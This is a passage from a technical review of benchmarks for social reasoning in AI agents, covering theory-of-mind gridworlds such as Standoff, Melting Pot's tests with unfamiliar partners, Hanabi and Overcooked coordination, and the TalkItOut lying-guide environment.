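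A harder control uses goggles that look opaque from a distance. The animal first handles the goggles and learns whether it can see through them, then faces someone wearing a pair. It has never watched anyone wear them, so it has to base any prediction about the wearer on its own experience. *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors* reports an experiment with a similar aim. The experimenters played the sounds of other birds from behind a closed window with a peephole, so the ravens could not use another bird's gaze as a cue while they hid their food.

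In *Chimpanzee Theory of Mind*, Andrews doubts that this line of work can settle the matter, and argues that the experiment Povinelli and Vonk proposed is open to their own criticism. Andrews would prefer to test whether animals look for an explanation when someone behaves oddly. The difficulty with testing prediction is that, once an experiment is over, a determined critic can nearly always write down a rule that fits its conditions.

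Penn and Povinelli's redesign of the competitive feeding experiment makes it harder to write rules that succeed without tracking a competitor's beliefs. Subjects first learn to fetch food alone, then to leave the better food to a dominant competitor. Only those that succeed go on to a third stage, which has at least eight conditions. These differ in what the competitor saw and in whether the experimenter then moved, removed, replaced or swapped the food. A rule that works in one condition tends to fail in another. If a subject succeeded in all of them without practice, it would be simpler to explain this by saying that it tracks what the competitor believes than by giving it a long list of separate rules.

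### Standoff

Standoff is the gridworld version of this redesign. The agent and a scripted opponent face each other across five boxes. The environment puts a large and a small treat into boxes, may then move the treats, and sometimes blocks the opponent's view with a wall. The opponent goes for the best treat it has seen, and it wins any contest because it is closer to the boxes. Both choose behind curtains, which serve the same purpose as the closed door in the chimpanzee experiment.

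Michelson and colleagues note that with five boxes, the reward for the large treat has to be more than five times the reward for the small one. Otherwise an agent could do well enough by always taking the small treat, without considering the opponent.

*Standoff* (Michelson, Sanyal and colleagues, 2024) lists every sequence of events that its rules allow. There are 296, or 47,040 counting different timings and box positions. In one of the hardest, the large treat goes into a box while the wall blocks the opponent's view. The wall opens, and the opponent sees the small treat go into another box. The wall closes again, and the two treats change places. The opponent will go to the box where it saw the small treat, which now holds the large one, so the agent should take the small treat. Taking the large treat whenever the opponent has not seen it would fail here, so the agent has to work out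 where the opponent will go.

Michelson (2023), in *Theory of Mind*, reports that standard reinforcement-learning methods mastered a preliminary navigation task but that none performed consistently on the tasks that measure theory of mind. The two-page summary includes no scores.

The 2024 experiments removed navigation and trial and error. A small neural network with a memory received a five-frame recording of the events and had to choose the right box. The researchers corrected it after each answer. When trained on all the sequences, it was right at least 97% of the time. Michelson and colleagues then copied the first two stages of the redesign, training it only on trials with no opponent or a fully informed one. It did badly when the opponent was uninformed or misinformed. In general, it was nearly perfect on new cases where the right treat was the same size as in training, and poor on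 the others.

This failure is less serious than it sounds, because no opponent in the training trials lacked information. The right answer was always to take the large treat when the agent was alone and the small one when an opponent was present, so the network could succeed without learning anything subtler.

Michelson, Sanyal and Kunda (2025), in *A Modular Framework for Analyzing Theory of Mind Learning in Competitive Tasks*, looked for the step at which learning goes wrong. They wrote a program that solves Standoff perfectly, with separate modules for steps such as working out what the agent sees, what its opponent sees, what its opponent believes and which box to choose. They then replaced modules with neural networks, which learned only from whether the final choice was right. *Leveraging first-person experience to infer third-person beliefs in a competitive gridworld task* reports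 the results. This time, some of the training sets included opponents that had failed to see a treat, and the researchers held back most false-belief cases for the test.

The module for the agent's own view of the treats carried over to the new cases almost perfectly. The module for the opponent's view did worst, even though it only has to determine whether a wall blocks the opponent's view at each of five moments. With it, the program chose the right box in 40–52% of the hardest trials, where guessing would give 20%. The researchers also tried using the same network for both characters, following the theory that people understand others by simulating them with their own minds, but this brought no consistent improvement. The networks were small and simple, and the researchers think other designs might do better, so the result is better evidence about this way of learning than about what larger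 models can do.

### Watching and acting in earlier studies

Two earlier projects had also rebuilt experiments from psychology. The observer that Rabinowitz and colleagues tested on hidden swaps in 2018, ToMnet, has three parts. The first, the character net, summarises how a particular agent behaved in past episodes. The second summarises what the agent has done so far in the current episode, and the third uses both summaries to predict what it will do next. For an agent with past episodes $\tau_1, \dots, \tau_N$, the character summary is a sum,

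$$e_{char} = \sum_{j=1}^{N} f_\theta(\tau_j)$$

where $f_\theta$ is a neural network that turns one episode into a list of numbers. Rabinowitz and colleagues trained ToMnet on many different agents, so it had to learn how to get to know a stranger quickly.

Their simplest experiment shows what this involves. Each agent chose among five actions with its own fixed probabilities, and a setting $\alpha$ determined how predictable the agents of one population were. An ideal observer that knows $\alpha$, and has seen an agent take the same action on all $n$ occasions, should expect that action again with probability

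$$P = \frac{\alpha + n}{5\alpha + n}$$

For a predictable population with $\alpha = 0.01$, a single observation raises the predicted probability that an agent will repeat the observed action from 20% to 96%. For a more random population with $\alpha = 3$, the probability rises only to 25%. ToMnet was trained on 1,000 agents from one population, and its predictions for that population were close to ideal. Its predictions were worse for agents from a different population, because it still predicted that they would behave like the agents it was trained on.

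The 2019 study *Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* required an agent to act on what it inferred, which ToMnet never has to do. A dominant character stood still somewhere in a grid, facing one of four directions, and a piece of food appeared nearby. The learning agent gained 1,000 points for eating the food if it was outside the dominant's field of view, lost 1,000 if it was inside, and lost 0.1 for every step.

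The researchers varied how the agent saw and moved. It saw the room either as a fixed map or from its own position, and moved either by compass direction or relative to the way it was facing. After 20 million steps, only the agent that both saw and moved from its own point of view did well. It ate the food in 93.4% of the cases in which it should have, and left it alone in 99.3% of the cases in which the dominant could see it. But the map worked better when the researchers trained a similar network only to classify whether the dominant could see the food. With the map, the network passed 90% accuracy after four rounds of training. Without it, the network had reached only about 83% after 20. A benchmark that tested only this classification would therefore have favoured the map, even though agents that used it did badly when they had to walk to the food.

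The study shows that an agent can learn, from reward alone, to act on where another character is facing, but it provides little evidence on whether the agent treats that character as able to see. The dominant never moves or competes, so the task would be the same if the dominant were replaced by a floodlight that poisoned any food it lit. The study also used no obstacles, whereas in the chimpanzee experiments obstacles determined what each animal could see.

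### Tests modelled on infant studies

Infants can't explain what they expect, so psychologists measure how long they look at something. An infant first watches a character repeatedly act in a similar way, such as by going to one of two toys. The experimenters then change the scene, and the infant tends to look longer if the character does something unexpected. Two benchmarks from 2021, the Baby Intuitions Benchmark and AGENT, apply this method to machines. A model is given videos and must score the unexpected ones as more surprising. The Baby Intuitions Benchmark covers what a character prefers and whether it treats an action as a means to a further goal, and AGENT adds physical settings such as ramps and bridges.

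Early results favoured models with built-in knowledge. Michelson and colleagues note that models like ToMnet did not generalise well to test videos that differed from the training videos. A model that had built-in knowledge of physics and inferred a character's likely goal from its actions handled such differences in the AGENT benchmark.

Both benchmarks leave out most interactions between characters. *An Infant-Cognition Inspired Machine Benchmark for Identifying Agency, Affiliation, Belief, and Intention* adds eight tasks that involve such interactions, each based on experiments with infants. Its baseline model, a Transformer (the type of network behind most language models), learned from the videos without labels. The model outperformed other data-driven models on an earlier benchmark but did less well on the new tasks. Predicting single characters better therefore did not mean understanding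 how characters relate, at least for a model that learned only from video.

Agents built on language models now do fairly well on tests adapted from these experiments when they can answer in words. In *ToM2Vec* (2026), an overseer watches one player use ingredients from a set of cupboards and another player rearrange them. The overseer must then say where the first player will look for each ingredient and, as a control, where the ingredients really are. Over 50 runs with different random seeds, the trained overseer scored 0.88. The same agent scored 0.74 without the training, so it already had much of the ability. A standard method that takes the most common of several answers also scored 0.88.

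### What an animal brings to the test

The chimpanzees tested in 2001 had years of experience with rivals and were not trained for the task. A learning agent starts without such experience and practises on the test itself. The first chimpanzee experiment had 528 main trials across all the animals, while the perspective-taking agents trained for at least 200,000 episodes each. An experiment designed to test a chimpanzee's existing understanding may therefore show only what an agent has memorised. *Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* acknowledges this problem. Psychologists call knowing what another person can see "level 1" perspective taking, and the paper proposes "level 0" for agents that match this ability only after extensive training.

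Animal researchers make the same objection to one another. In 1990, Povinelli and others found that chimpanzees preferred to ask for food from a person who had seen it hidden rather than from one who had not. Hare and colleagues give this result little weight because the chimpanzees needed scores of trials with feedback to learn the preference, and an attempt to replicate the result with another group failed.

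One reply is to keep the critical conditions out of training, as Standoff does. The score on new sequences then becomes the result, and the 97% score on familiar ones matters little. A second reply is that an agent's history is at least on record, whereas nobody knows everything a chimpanzee has seen. A researcher can raise one group of agents with translucent glass and another without it, as Michelson and colleagues suggest, and compare how the two groups react to an opponent behind a pane.

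Researchers can also look for the relevant information inside the network, as *Mind the gap* (2022) recommends, but this is not enough by itself. In the perspective-taking study, researchers could tell from the internal activity of three of the four types of agent whether the dominant saw the food, but only one type used this information well.

Even with these replies, it is unclear what a failure means. A chimpanzee has watched many rivals walk past food they did not know about, but a Standoff agent that has met only informed opponents has not. A chimpanzee raised only among informed rivals might fail too. In 2021, Michelson and colleagues planned to address part of this problem with preliminary rooms where an agent would learn that competitors see much as it does and take any food they notice. If an agent with that background passed the misinformed condition in its first few trials, the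 charge of memorising would no longer apply, but Penn and Povinelli's objection still would, as it does to the chimpanzees.

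## Starting from social situations and unfamiliar partners: Melting Pot

Penn and Povinelli's objection matters only to someone who wants to show that a particular ability produced a behaviour. Leibo and colleagues, at DeepMind and Google Brain, asked the more practical question of whether a group of agents that does well on its own will still do well when strangers join it. Their 2021 benchmark, Melting Pot, therefore scores agents only on the reward they collect. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded it to more than 50 simulated worlds and more than 250 tests.

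### The case for testing among strangers

Leibo and colleagues give the example of a company that makes self-driving cars and does not know whether they will be a small minority among human drivers and rival brands or most of the traffic. The proportion could change overnight, for instance if a competitor recalls its cars. The company needs to know how its own cars will perform in each mixture. A profile of their skills would be a poor substitute, because nobody can say how much gaze following or false-belief reasoning a busy junction requires.

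Measuring results directly also captures social abilities that tests built from a list would miss. Agapiou and colleagues name many human social abilities, including persuasion, reputational concern and trust, but they don't build a test for each. If a situation rewards an ability that nobody thought to name, an agent that has it will still score higher.

Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo (2012) had argued earlier, in *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments*, that intelligence tests need other agents in them. They started from the puzzling result that humans scored about as well as some fairly simple programs on a test meant for both humans and machines. One possible explanation was that test-takers rarely met another agent, so social intelligence hardly affected their scores.

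A designer who adds other agents to a test needs to know how intelligent they are, because doing well among very simple agents is not what people usually mean by social intelligence. But measuring their intelligence requires another test with other agents in it. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues discuss a proposed solution, the Darwin-Wallace distribution. It starts with a population of mostly very simple agents, lets them interact, replaces those that do badly, and repeats, so that each generation faces a more demanding society. They say this process appears to be intractable.

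As a practical shortcut, Melting Pot trains the other agents by ordinary reinforcement learning and reserves them for testing. The approach is still circular, because the difficulty of a test depends on how competent those agents are.

### How a scenario works

Leibo and colleagues call the physical part of a world the substrate. It includes the map, the objects and the rules for how things move. A scenario is a substrate plus a background population, meaning a set of agents that the agents under test have never met. Testing takes four steps:

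1. A research team trains its own agents, the focal population, on the substrate. It can use any method and train for as long as it likes, but it has no access to the background population.
2. The scenario sets how many players come from each population.
3. The benchmark draws the players at random from the two populations.
4. They play without any further training, and the benchmark records the focal players' rewards.

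In resident mode, focal players outnumber background players, and the scenarios mostly test whether the focal players' established cooperation survives a few outsiders. In visitor mode, background players are the majority, and the focal players often have to notice and follow local conventions. The 2021 version also has a universalization mode, which fills every place with copies of a single focal agent to show what would happen if everyone behaved that way.

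Version 2.0 added roles, which let players in the same world have different abilities or interests. In its predator and prey worlds, for example, a team trains agents for each role, and the scenario specifies how many agents it needs for each.

Because the benchmark draws players at random, a focal population can't rely on a fixed division of labour. Suppose a team trains seven agents, one of which always does the chores while the other six never do. Version 2.0 can draw the same agent more than once, so with four focal places, nobody would do the chores in $(6/7)^4$, or 54%, of episodes. Agents do better if they can see what needs doing and do it themselves.

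### The focal score

The main score is the mean return per focal player, where a player's return is its total reward over an episode. With $N$ players, of whom $m$ are focal, the score for one episode is

$$\bar{R}_{focal} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i R_i$$

where $R_i$ is the return of player $i$, and $c_i$ is 1 for a focal player and 0 for a background player. The benchmark averages this over many episodes.

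Suppose seven players collect apples worth one point each. The four focal players collect 30, 26, 14 and 10 apples, and the three background players collect 50 each. The score is the focal players' average, $(30+26+14+10)/4 = 20$. The background players' apples don't count.

The score would also be 20 if one focal player took 80 apples and the other three got none. Agapiou and colleagues acknowledge that the measure does not reflect how rewards are distributed. They suggest secondary measures, such as the mean return of the background players, which would show whether the focal agents did well by making the background players worse off.

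A focal agent can sometimes raise its score by exploiting its partners. In the Coins substrate, two players collect coins in two colours. Any coin earns the collector one point, but if it is the other player's colour, the other player loses two points. When the partner takes only its own colour, a focal agent gets the highest score by taking every coin it can. A high score therefore shows that an agent did well for itself with unfamiliar partners, but not whether it cooperated with them.

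### Clean Up

Clean Up is a social dilemma, a situation in which each player does best by leaving the work to others but everyone suffers if nobody does it. Seven players each earn a point for every apple they eat. The apples grow in an orchard beside a river that steadily becomes polluted. They grow more slowly as pollution rises and stop growing beyond a certain level. A player can clean only the water just in front of it, so it has to leave the orchard to clean the river. Players can also fire a beam that removes another player for 50 steps.

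The river and the orchard work the same way in every scenario, but the best behaviour depends on the strangers:

- **Altruists.** Three focal players join four background players who spend much of their time cleaning and never react to freeloaders. The focal players should eat, because any time they spend cleaning is wasted.
- **Free riders.** Three background players eat and never clean. The four focal players should all clean at once, so that apples grow faster than the free riders can eat them.
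- **Turn-takers.** Four background players alternate between 200 steps of cleaning and 200 steps of eating. Some of the focal players should clean while they eat.
- **A reciprocator.** One background player cleans only while at least two others are cleaning. A more suspicious version waits for three.

A focal agent is not told which strangers it has met, so it must infer this from their behaviour. Always eating would be ideal among the altruists, but four agents that did this among the free riders would soon run out of apples. The label "reciprocity" describes only some of this world's scenarios, though designers who start from a list of skills might apply it to the whole world.

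### Collaborative Cooking

Collaborative Cooking is a coordination task in which the players want the same thing and have to fit their actions together. It is based on a simplified version of the video game Overcooked that Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) introduced in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. In their version, two cooks put three onions (tomatoes in Melting Pot) in a pot, wait 20 steps, put the soup in a dish and serve it. Both cooks then receive 20 points.

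In the Asymmetric kitchen, each cook has a separate half of the map. In one half, the serving counter is close to the pots and the tomatoes are far away, while in the other the tomatoes are close and the serving counter is far away. Either cook could do the whole job alone, but they produce more if one fills the pots and the other serves.

This kitchen has three scenarios. In the first, the stranger is a skilled cook that already specialises in one part of the work, and the focal agent has to do the other part. In the second, the stranger is the same kind of cook from an earlier point in training, so it is less reliable. In the third, the stranger never moves, and the focal agent has to recognise this and do everything itself.

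### The 2022 baselines

Agapiou and colleagues tested two general-purpose learning methods, ACB and V-MPO, and one designed for worlds with several agents, OPRE. They also trained prosocial versions, in which agents shared their rewards. They ran each method three times on every substrate and trained each agent for a billion steps, about 33 times as many as in the SocialAI experiments.

Melting Pot rescales scores so that the worst agent in each scenario gets 0 and the best gets 1, which allows comparison across worlds. It includes an agent that acts at random, as a rough lower limit, and "exploiters", which train directly on the test scenario, as a rough upper limit.

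ACB did best on average, followed by V-MPO and then OPRE. The agents scored above random in most substrates but left a lot of room for improvement. They scored close to random in Collaborative Cooking, the capture-the-flag version of Paintball, and Running with Scissors, a spatial version of rock-paper-scissors. Training agents on shared rewards lowered scores overall, but in Clean Up only these prosocial agents did significantly better than random.

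In 2021 the ranking was V-MPO, OPRE, ACB. Agapiou and colleagues think ACB rose mainly because they had added PopArt, which helps learning when rewards differ greatly in size. If so, the ranking changed for a reason unrelated to social ability.

The Collaborative Cooking scores are an even weaker measure of how well agents work with unfamiliar partners. Earlier studies had given agents small extra rewards for intermediate steps such as filling a pot. The Melting Pot baselines trained without them, and Agapiou and colleagues attribute the low scores to this. The exploiters' results support that explanation. In three of the two-player kitchens, an exploiter trained for a billion steps beside a partner who never moved and still did no better than random. That scenario requires no coordination, so the agents had failed to learn to cook. When the partner was a skilled cook, the random agent scored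 best because it stayed out of the way.

The rescaling can also mislead. In Coins, the random agent did so badly that all the trained agents looked good by comparison, although none had learned to cooperate. Melting Pot doesn't require anyone to name skills, but a low score is as ambiguous as one in ShowMe or DiverseExit, so someone still has to watch the agents to find out what went wrong.

Agapiou and colleagues include a chart of the concepts that each substrate involves, but they call it a rough guide and warn readers not to treat it as "a serious theoretical attempt to classify multi-agent situations". Readers can easily overlook this warning because the chart looks much like a table of skills. Some substrates are also easy to label by skill. In Hidden Agenda, for example, players have to identify impostors. The organisers of a later Melting Pot contest estimated ability profiles from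 agents' scores.

### Why self-play fails with new partners

In self-play, an agent trains with copies of itself. Self-play had produced superhuman chess and Go players by the late 2010s, so it was reasonable to hope it would also produce good teammates.

Carroll and colleagues explain why it often didn't. In a purely competitive game, if an agent prepares for a perfect opponent, the opponent's mistakes can only help it. In one of their examples, the agent expects 3 points and gets 7. In a cooperative game, assuming a perfect partner can leave the agent with less than it expected. It chooses a plan worth 8 points if its partner does the right thing, but the partner does something else and they get 1.

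They tested this in Overcooked with a model trained to imitate recorded human games. Self-play agents did very well with their own copies but much worse with the human model. Agents that had trained with a separate human model did better with it than self-play agents did. The pattern was similar but weaker with real people.

The problem is starker in Hanabi, a cooperative card game. Players can see their partner's cards but not their own, and they give each other a limited number of hints about which cards to play. Because hints are scarce, good players rely on conventions, such as taking a hint about a card to mean "play this now". In *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), some independently trained agents scored essentially zero when paired with others. *Diverse Agents for Ad-Hoc Cooperation in Hanabi* (2019) summarises the drop as from 20–22 points out of 25 in self-play to 0–5.

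*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer et al., 2020) illustrates the cause with a simple game. You and a stranger each choose one of ten levers, and you score only if you choose the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Self-play agents settle on one of the nine because it is worth more, but separately trained agents settle on different ones. Two strangers choosing among the nine at random would average $1/9$ of a point, so they should both choose the 0.9 lever, the only one that stands out.

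Hu and colleagues' training method, Other-Play, prevents agents from relying on such arbitrary choices. In Hanabi, it shuffles the colours separately for each player during training, so a private code such as "blue means discard" no longer works. Basic self-play agents averaged 23.97 points with their training partners but 2.52 with other agents trained by the same method. Other-Play raised the average with other agents to 15.32, or 22.07 when combined with an additional training task.

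They also recruited 20 people from a board-game club, who averaged 15.75 points with an Other-Play agent and 9.15 with a leading self-play agent.

Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, fixed most of the failures with unfamiliar partners in Overcooked by training agents on a wider range of positions, including ones that might come up with an unknown partner. The older agents had largely been failing because strangers led them into unfamiliar positions, not because they couldn't coordinate. Gessler and colleagues conclude that the original game is unsuitable for testing coordination with strangers, which also weakens the case for the kitchens that Melting Pot borrowed from it. In their replacement, Overcooked V2, training on more positions is not enough for agents to coordinate with strangers.

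### Choosing the strangers

Scripted partners give the designer the most control. In one Coins scenario, the partner reacts to a single stolen coin by taking coins of any colour for 100 steps. If an agent keeps stealing, the designer knows which behaviour it failed to respond to. But someone has to write each script, and agents can come to depend on the partners they train with. *Evaluating the Rainbow DQN Agent in Hanabi with Unseen Partners* (Canaan, Togelius and colleagues, 2020) found that self-play agents cooperated badly with simple rule-based partners. Agents trained with those partners, even a mixture of them, did badly with copies of themselves.

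Trained partners provide variety with less effort. Agapiou and colleagues produced aggressive strangers by training them alongside agents that earned extra reward for firing their beams, and used earlier versions of good cooks as less skilled ones. For behaviour that is hard to describe with a reward, such as cleaning only when others clean, they trained a neural network in basic skills and wrote a short program to decide when to use each one. This is probably the best compromise for a world like Clean Up, because the designer controls the stranger's strategy without programming every movement.

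The easiest way to get unfamiliar trained partners is to run the same training method again with a different random seed. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested whether such partners are different enough to count as unfamiliar. They built 22 versions of Other-Play that differed in technical details, as versions by independent teams might, and kept the 11 that played well. In a cooperative card game called Yokai, agents scored 4.89 with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions. This suggests that agents from separate runs are an adequate substitute for agents from separate teams, at least for one method in one game.

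Agents from other training runs are a poor substitute for human partners, because agents from separate runs can learn the same conventions even when no human player uses them. The self-play agent averaged 20.99 points with agents from other runs but only 9.15 with the board-game players. Newer methods have the same problem. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) tested Hanabi agents from a method that encourages randomness during training. These agents averaged 24.43 points with agents from other runs but only 11.64 with bots trained on games between humans.

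Real people are too slow for training, so models of human play can stand in for them, but these models need recorded games to learn from. Carroll and colleagues had only about 16 recorded games per kitchen. Their human models sometimes got stuck walking into each other until the researchers added a rule to free them. The newer Hanabi bots learned from more than 147,000 human games. Such models are useful for choosing which agents to test with people, but Carroll and colleagues found a weaker effect with real players, which is a reason not to trust the models for exact numbers.

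### Progress in 2025 and 2026

Agents have become much better at cooperating with new partners. Chirra and colleagues gave language models a description of a game and two hours to write a program that plays it well with unfamiliar partners. The models could test a program with copies of itself, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 also wrote other partners for its tests. The models had no access to the internet, the game's source code or programs from other runs. Each run started afresh with a differently worded prompt.

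The table shows average scores in the six standard Overcooked V2 kitchens. "Other runs" means an agent played with partners from separate runs of the same method. The last column shows scores for programs written by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

| Kitchen | Self-play, with itself | Self-play, other runs | Best of four earlier methods, other runs | GPT-6 Astra, other runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demo Cook Simple | 172 | 36 | 112 | 191 |
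| Demo Cook Wide | 195 | 40 | 62 | 211 |
| Grounded Coordination Simple | 154 | −55 | 46 | 137 |
| Grounded Coordination Ring | 164 | −12 | 6 | 150 |
| Test-time Simple | 145 | −81 | 6 | 155 |
| Test-time Wide | 194 | −30 | 23 | 177 |

In the two test-time kitchens, partners have to establish a convention while they play, so these programs must be able to adapt to each other. Programs written by different models also worked well together. In one version of Yokai, the two best models scored 6.9 and 6.5 when paired with other runs, compared with 5.7 for human pairs in a small earlier sample.

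The models don't seem to have simply memorised the kitchens, since GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six and the programs also did well in two new ones that Chirra and colleagues designed. It is harder to rule out that the models agree because they learned from similar text, which would make them less like strangers than the older agents, which started with no prior knowledge. But people also bring shared background knowledge when they cooperate with someone new, so relying on it isn't obviously cheating.

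The instructions also mattered. When Chirra and colleagues asked models to get the best score with a copy of themselves, more capable models scored higher with copies, but the gap between those scores and their scores with partners from other runs also widened. Greater capability therefore does not automatically make an agent a better partner for strangers, because it also helps the agent find private conventions if that is its goal.

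In Hanabi, the programs scored lower with one another than the best earlier agents did, but higher with a bot that follows conventions used by human players. A program written by Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 14.87 points with this bot, compared with at most 5.56 for the earlier methods. When the model was first given a description of the conventions, the average rose to 20.25, close to the 21.05 that the bot scores with a copy of itself. Chirra and colleagues did not test any of the programs with people.

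In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to play Overcooked with ordinary reinforcement learning, but varied both its partners and the kitchens. The agent also learned to predict what would happen next, which depends partly on what its partner does. They then paired it and five other agents with 73 people in two of the original Overcooked kitchens. It scored highest, and people rated it the most adaptable, although it had never trained in those kitchens and four of the others had. In 100 other kitchens that were new to all the agents, the methods that train in a single kitchen failed. Melting Pot would not have revealed this weakness, because it always lets agents train in the world where it tests them.

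All these recent results come from games in which partners share a reward. Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* that strangers may also want different things, in which case an agent has to cooperate with those who reciprocate without letting others exploit it. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025) report in *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* that their agent, which adjusts its policy using records of how others behaved, outperformed earlier methods with unfamiliar teammates and opponents, including on Melting Pot. But the large gains from coding agents are in Overcooked V2 and Yokai, where a stranger may be confusing but never tries to exploit the agent. A program for Clean Up would also have to recognise free riders and decide how to respond to them.

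## Can a test isolate the detection of a lying informant?

A lying informant is harder to recognise than a free rider in Clean Up. An agent can identify the free rider by watching, because it eats and never goes to the river, but a false direction can't be told from a true one until somebody acts on it. The simplest test of detecting a lying informant is TalkItOut, the room with two guides and a wizard that Kovač and colleagues built before the other SocialAI environments. They meant it to require several skills, including inferring that someone has bad intentions. Its scores are poor evidence of whether an agent makes that inference, and games with hidden opponents have some of the same problems.

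### The rules of TalkItOut

The agent starts in a room with four doors, one of which is the exit. A wizard and two guides stand in random places, and each answers "Where is the exit" if the agent asks from close by. The honest guide names the right door, the lying guide names a wrong one, and the wizard names the honest guide, as in "Ask John". To leave, the agent must stand at the exit and say "Open sesame", one of 64 phrases it can form in version 0.1. If it says this at a wrong door, the episode ends without a reward.

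The guides are named Jack and John, and either may be the liar in any episode. The colours of the doors and characters also change. The agent can see whether a character is a wizard or a guide, but not whether the character is honest or lying. These precautions work well against simple shortcuts, since an agent gains nothing by always trusting John or whoever is blue.

Version 0.1 allows 40 steps. Version 1.0 allows 100, but characters answer only after the agent has greeted them with "How are you?"

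In the appendices to both versions, Kovač and colleagues explain that the liar chooses a false direction each time the agent asks. It may therefore name the red door at first and the green one a moment later, whereas the honest guide always gives the same answer. This changes what the test measures, because an agent can expose the liar without the wizard by repeating its question.

### What each strategy earns

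An agent that ignores everyone and walks to a random door succeeds 25% of the time. If it asks one guide and believes the answer, it succeeds 50% of the time, because half of the guides lie. Asking both guides once leaves the agent to choose between the two doors they named, so it still succeeds 50% of the time.

Repeated questions help more. The appendices don't give the probabilities with which the liar chooses, but suppose it picks at random among the three wrong doors each time. It then gives the same answer $k$ times in a row with probability $(1/3)^{k-1}$. An agent could pick a guide, ask it $k$ times, follow its directions if they agree, and go to the other guide if they don't. This fails only when the agent has picked the liar and the liar happens to repeat itself, so the success rate is

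$$P = 1 - \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{3}\right)^{k-1}$$

| Strategy | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Walk to any door | 25% |
| Ask one guide and believe it | 50% |
| Ask both guides once, then choose between their doors | 50% |
| Ask one guide twice, and switch if it contradicts itself | 83% |
| Ask one guide three times, and switch if it contradicts itself | 94% |
| Ask the wizard, then the guide it names | 100% |

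These strategies take different amounts of time, and slower successes earn less. If walking straight to a door takes 10 steps, asking one guide first takes 18, and asking the wizard and then a guide takes 28, the average rewards in version 0.1 are about 0.19, 0.30 and 0.37. Consulting the wizard doubles a trusting agent's success rate but raises its reward by only about a quarter. Version 1.0 has a longer time limit, so the same step counts would give 0.23, 0.42 and 0.75. An agent therefore has much more to gain from finding the wizard in that version, even if the greetings add a few steps.

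### Scores with and without the liar

The table gives success rates with the liar for both versions, and without it for version 0.1. Version 1.0 shows the results without the liar only as learning curves.

| Agent | Version 0.1, with liar | Version 0.1, no liar | Version 1.0, with liar |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with bonus for new phrases | 23.6% | 99.6% | 12% |
| PPO | 25.9% | 25.2% | 25% |
| PPO without information from partners | 26.0% | 24.6% | 25% |
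| Random actions | 0.2% | 0.5% | Not tested |

In version 0.1, the agent in the third row could see the other characters but not hear them, and in version 1.0 it could do neither. Training in version 0.1 was also slightly shorter, at 28 million steps.

The standard PPO agent scored 25%, but it would have scored about 50% by believing whichever guide it met first. It had not learned to use directions at all, so its score does not show a failure to detect the liar.

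The agent with the bonus could question an honest guide and use the answer, but with the liar present it scored lower than an agent that guesses. The gap of about two points in version 0.1 is small but probably real, since a Welch's t-test on the published means and standard deviations gives a t of about 6.5. In version 1.0 the gap is 13 points.

Kovač and colleagues tried several changes to the network in version 0.1, such as other ways of processing the text and the view of the room. The modified agents also solved the room without the liar but failed in the room with the liar. They conclude from the later version that the liar adds more social complexity than their agents can handle.

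### What else changes when the liar leaves

Without the liar, there is only one guide, who is always right, so the agent can ignore the wizard. With the liar, the plan with the highest reward is to find the wizard, remember a name, find the character with that name, ask again and then go to the door. The comparison between 99.6% and 23.6% therefore reflects both the need to cope with false information and the need to hold two conversations in the right order. Kovač and colleagues mention both changes, but their experiment can't show which one made the agents fail.

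The bonus for new phrases may create a third difference, which they do not discuss. The honest guide can give only one direction and the liar can give three, so removing the liar cuts the number of different directions from four to one. With the settings of version 1.0 and the formula from the 2023 preprint, each new phrase is worth about 0.6, so the three lies together are worth about 1.8, while leaving by the right door earns at most 1.

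This could explain why the agent with the bonus did worse than guessing. It may have stayed with the liar until time ran out, or it may have heard so many lies that it followed one of them. The second failure is very different because the agent uses what it hears but believes the wrong informant. The success rate can't distinguish the two. Counting how often each agent ran out of time and how often it chose a door the liar had named would show which happened.

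### A comparison that keeps the conversations the same

A better design would make the agent hold the same conversations whether or not anyone lies. For example, each room could have two doors, a wizard and one guide. The wizard says whether the guide is honest, and the guide stays silent until the agent has spoken to the wizard. The guide names the right door in half of the rooms and the wrong door in the other half, and it never changes its answer. Researchers can then score the rooms with an honest guide separately from those with a lying one.

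| What the agent does | Honest rooms | Lying rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores both characters | 50% | 50% |
| Believes the guide | 100% | 0% |
| Believes an honest guide, guesses after a warning | 100% | 50% |
| Takes the other door after a warning | 100% | 100% |

An agent that scores 100% in the honest rooms must have mastered the order of the conversations, so a lower score in the lying rooms would come from how it handles the lie. The bonus would no longer favour the liar, because every guide gives one direction. Training agents in honest rooms first would also help, because they would learn the routine before they meet a false statement.

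This still wouldn't distinguish a lie from an ordinary error. One could replace the guide with a signpost that points the wrong way in half of the rooms, and have the wizard say which way it faces. The agent would need the same strategy, and if it started without any knowledge, it would have no reason to do better with the guide than with the signpost. An agent built on a language model might treat them differently, because it has read a great deal about people who lie. The agents of 2021 had no such background, so for them the guide's answer was a lie mostly because the designers described it as one.

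### Obeying the wizard

An agent that scored 100% in the original TalkItOut might not have inferred anyone's intentions. Kovač and colleagues say that it would have to infer that the wizard means well, and from this that one guide has good intentions and the other bad ones. But the wizard never lies, so over many thousands of episodes an agent could simply learn that doing what the wizard says earns a reward. It would behave the same way if the lying guide were instead deaf or badly informed. The wizard's "Ask John" is an instruction, much like the "go to the red door" tasks that the SocialAI project wanted to move beyond.

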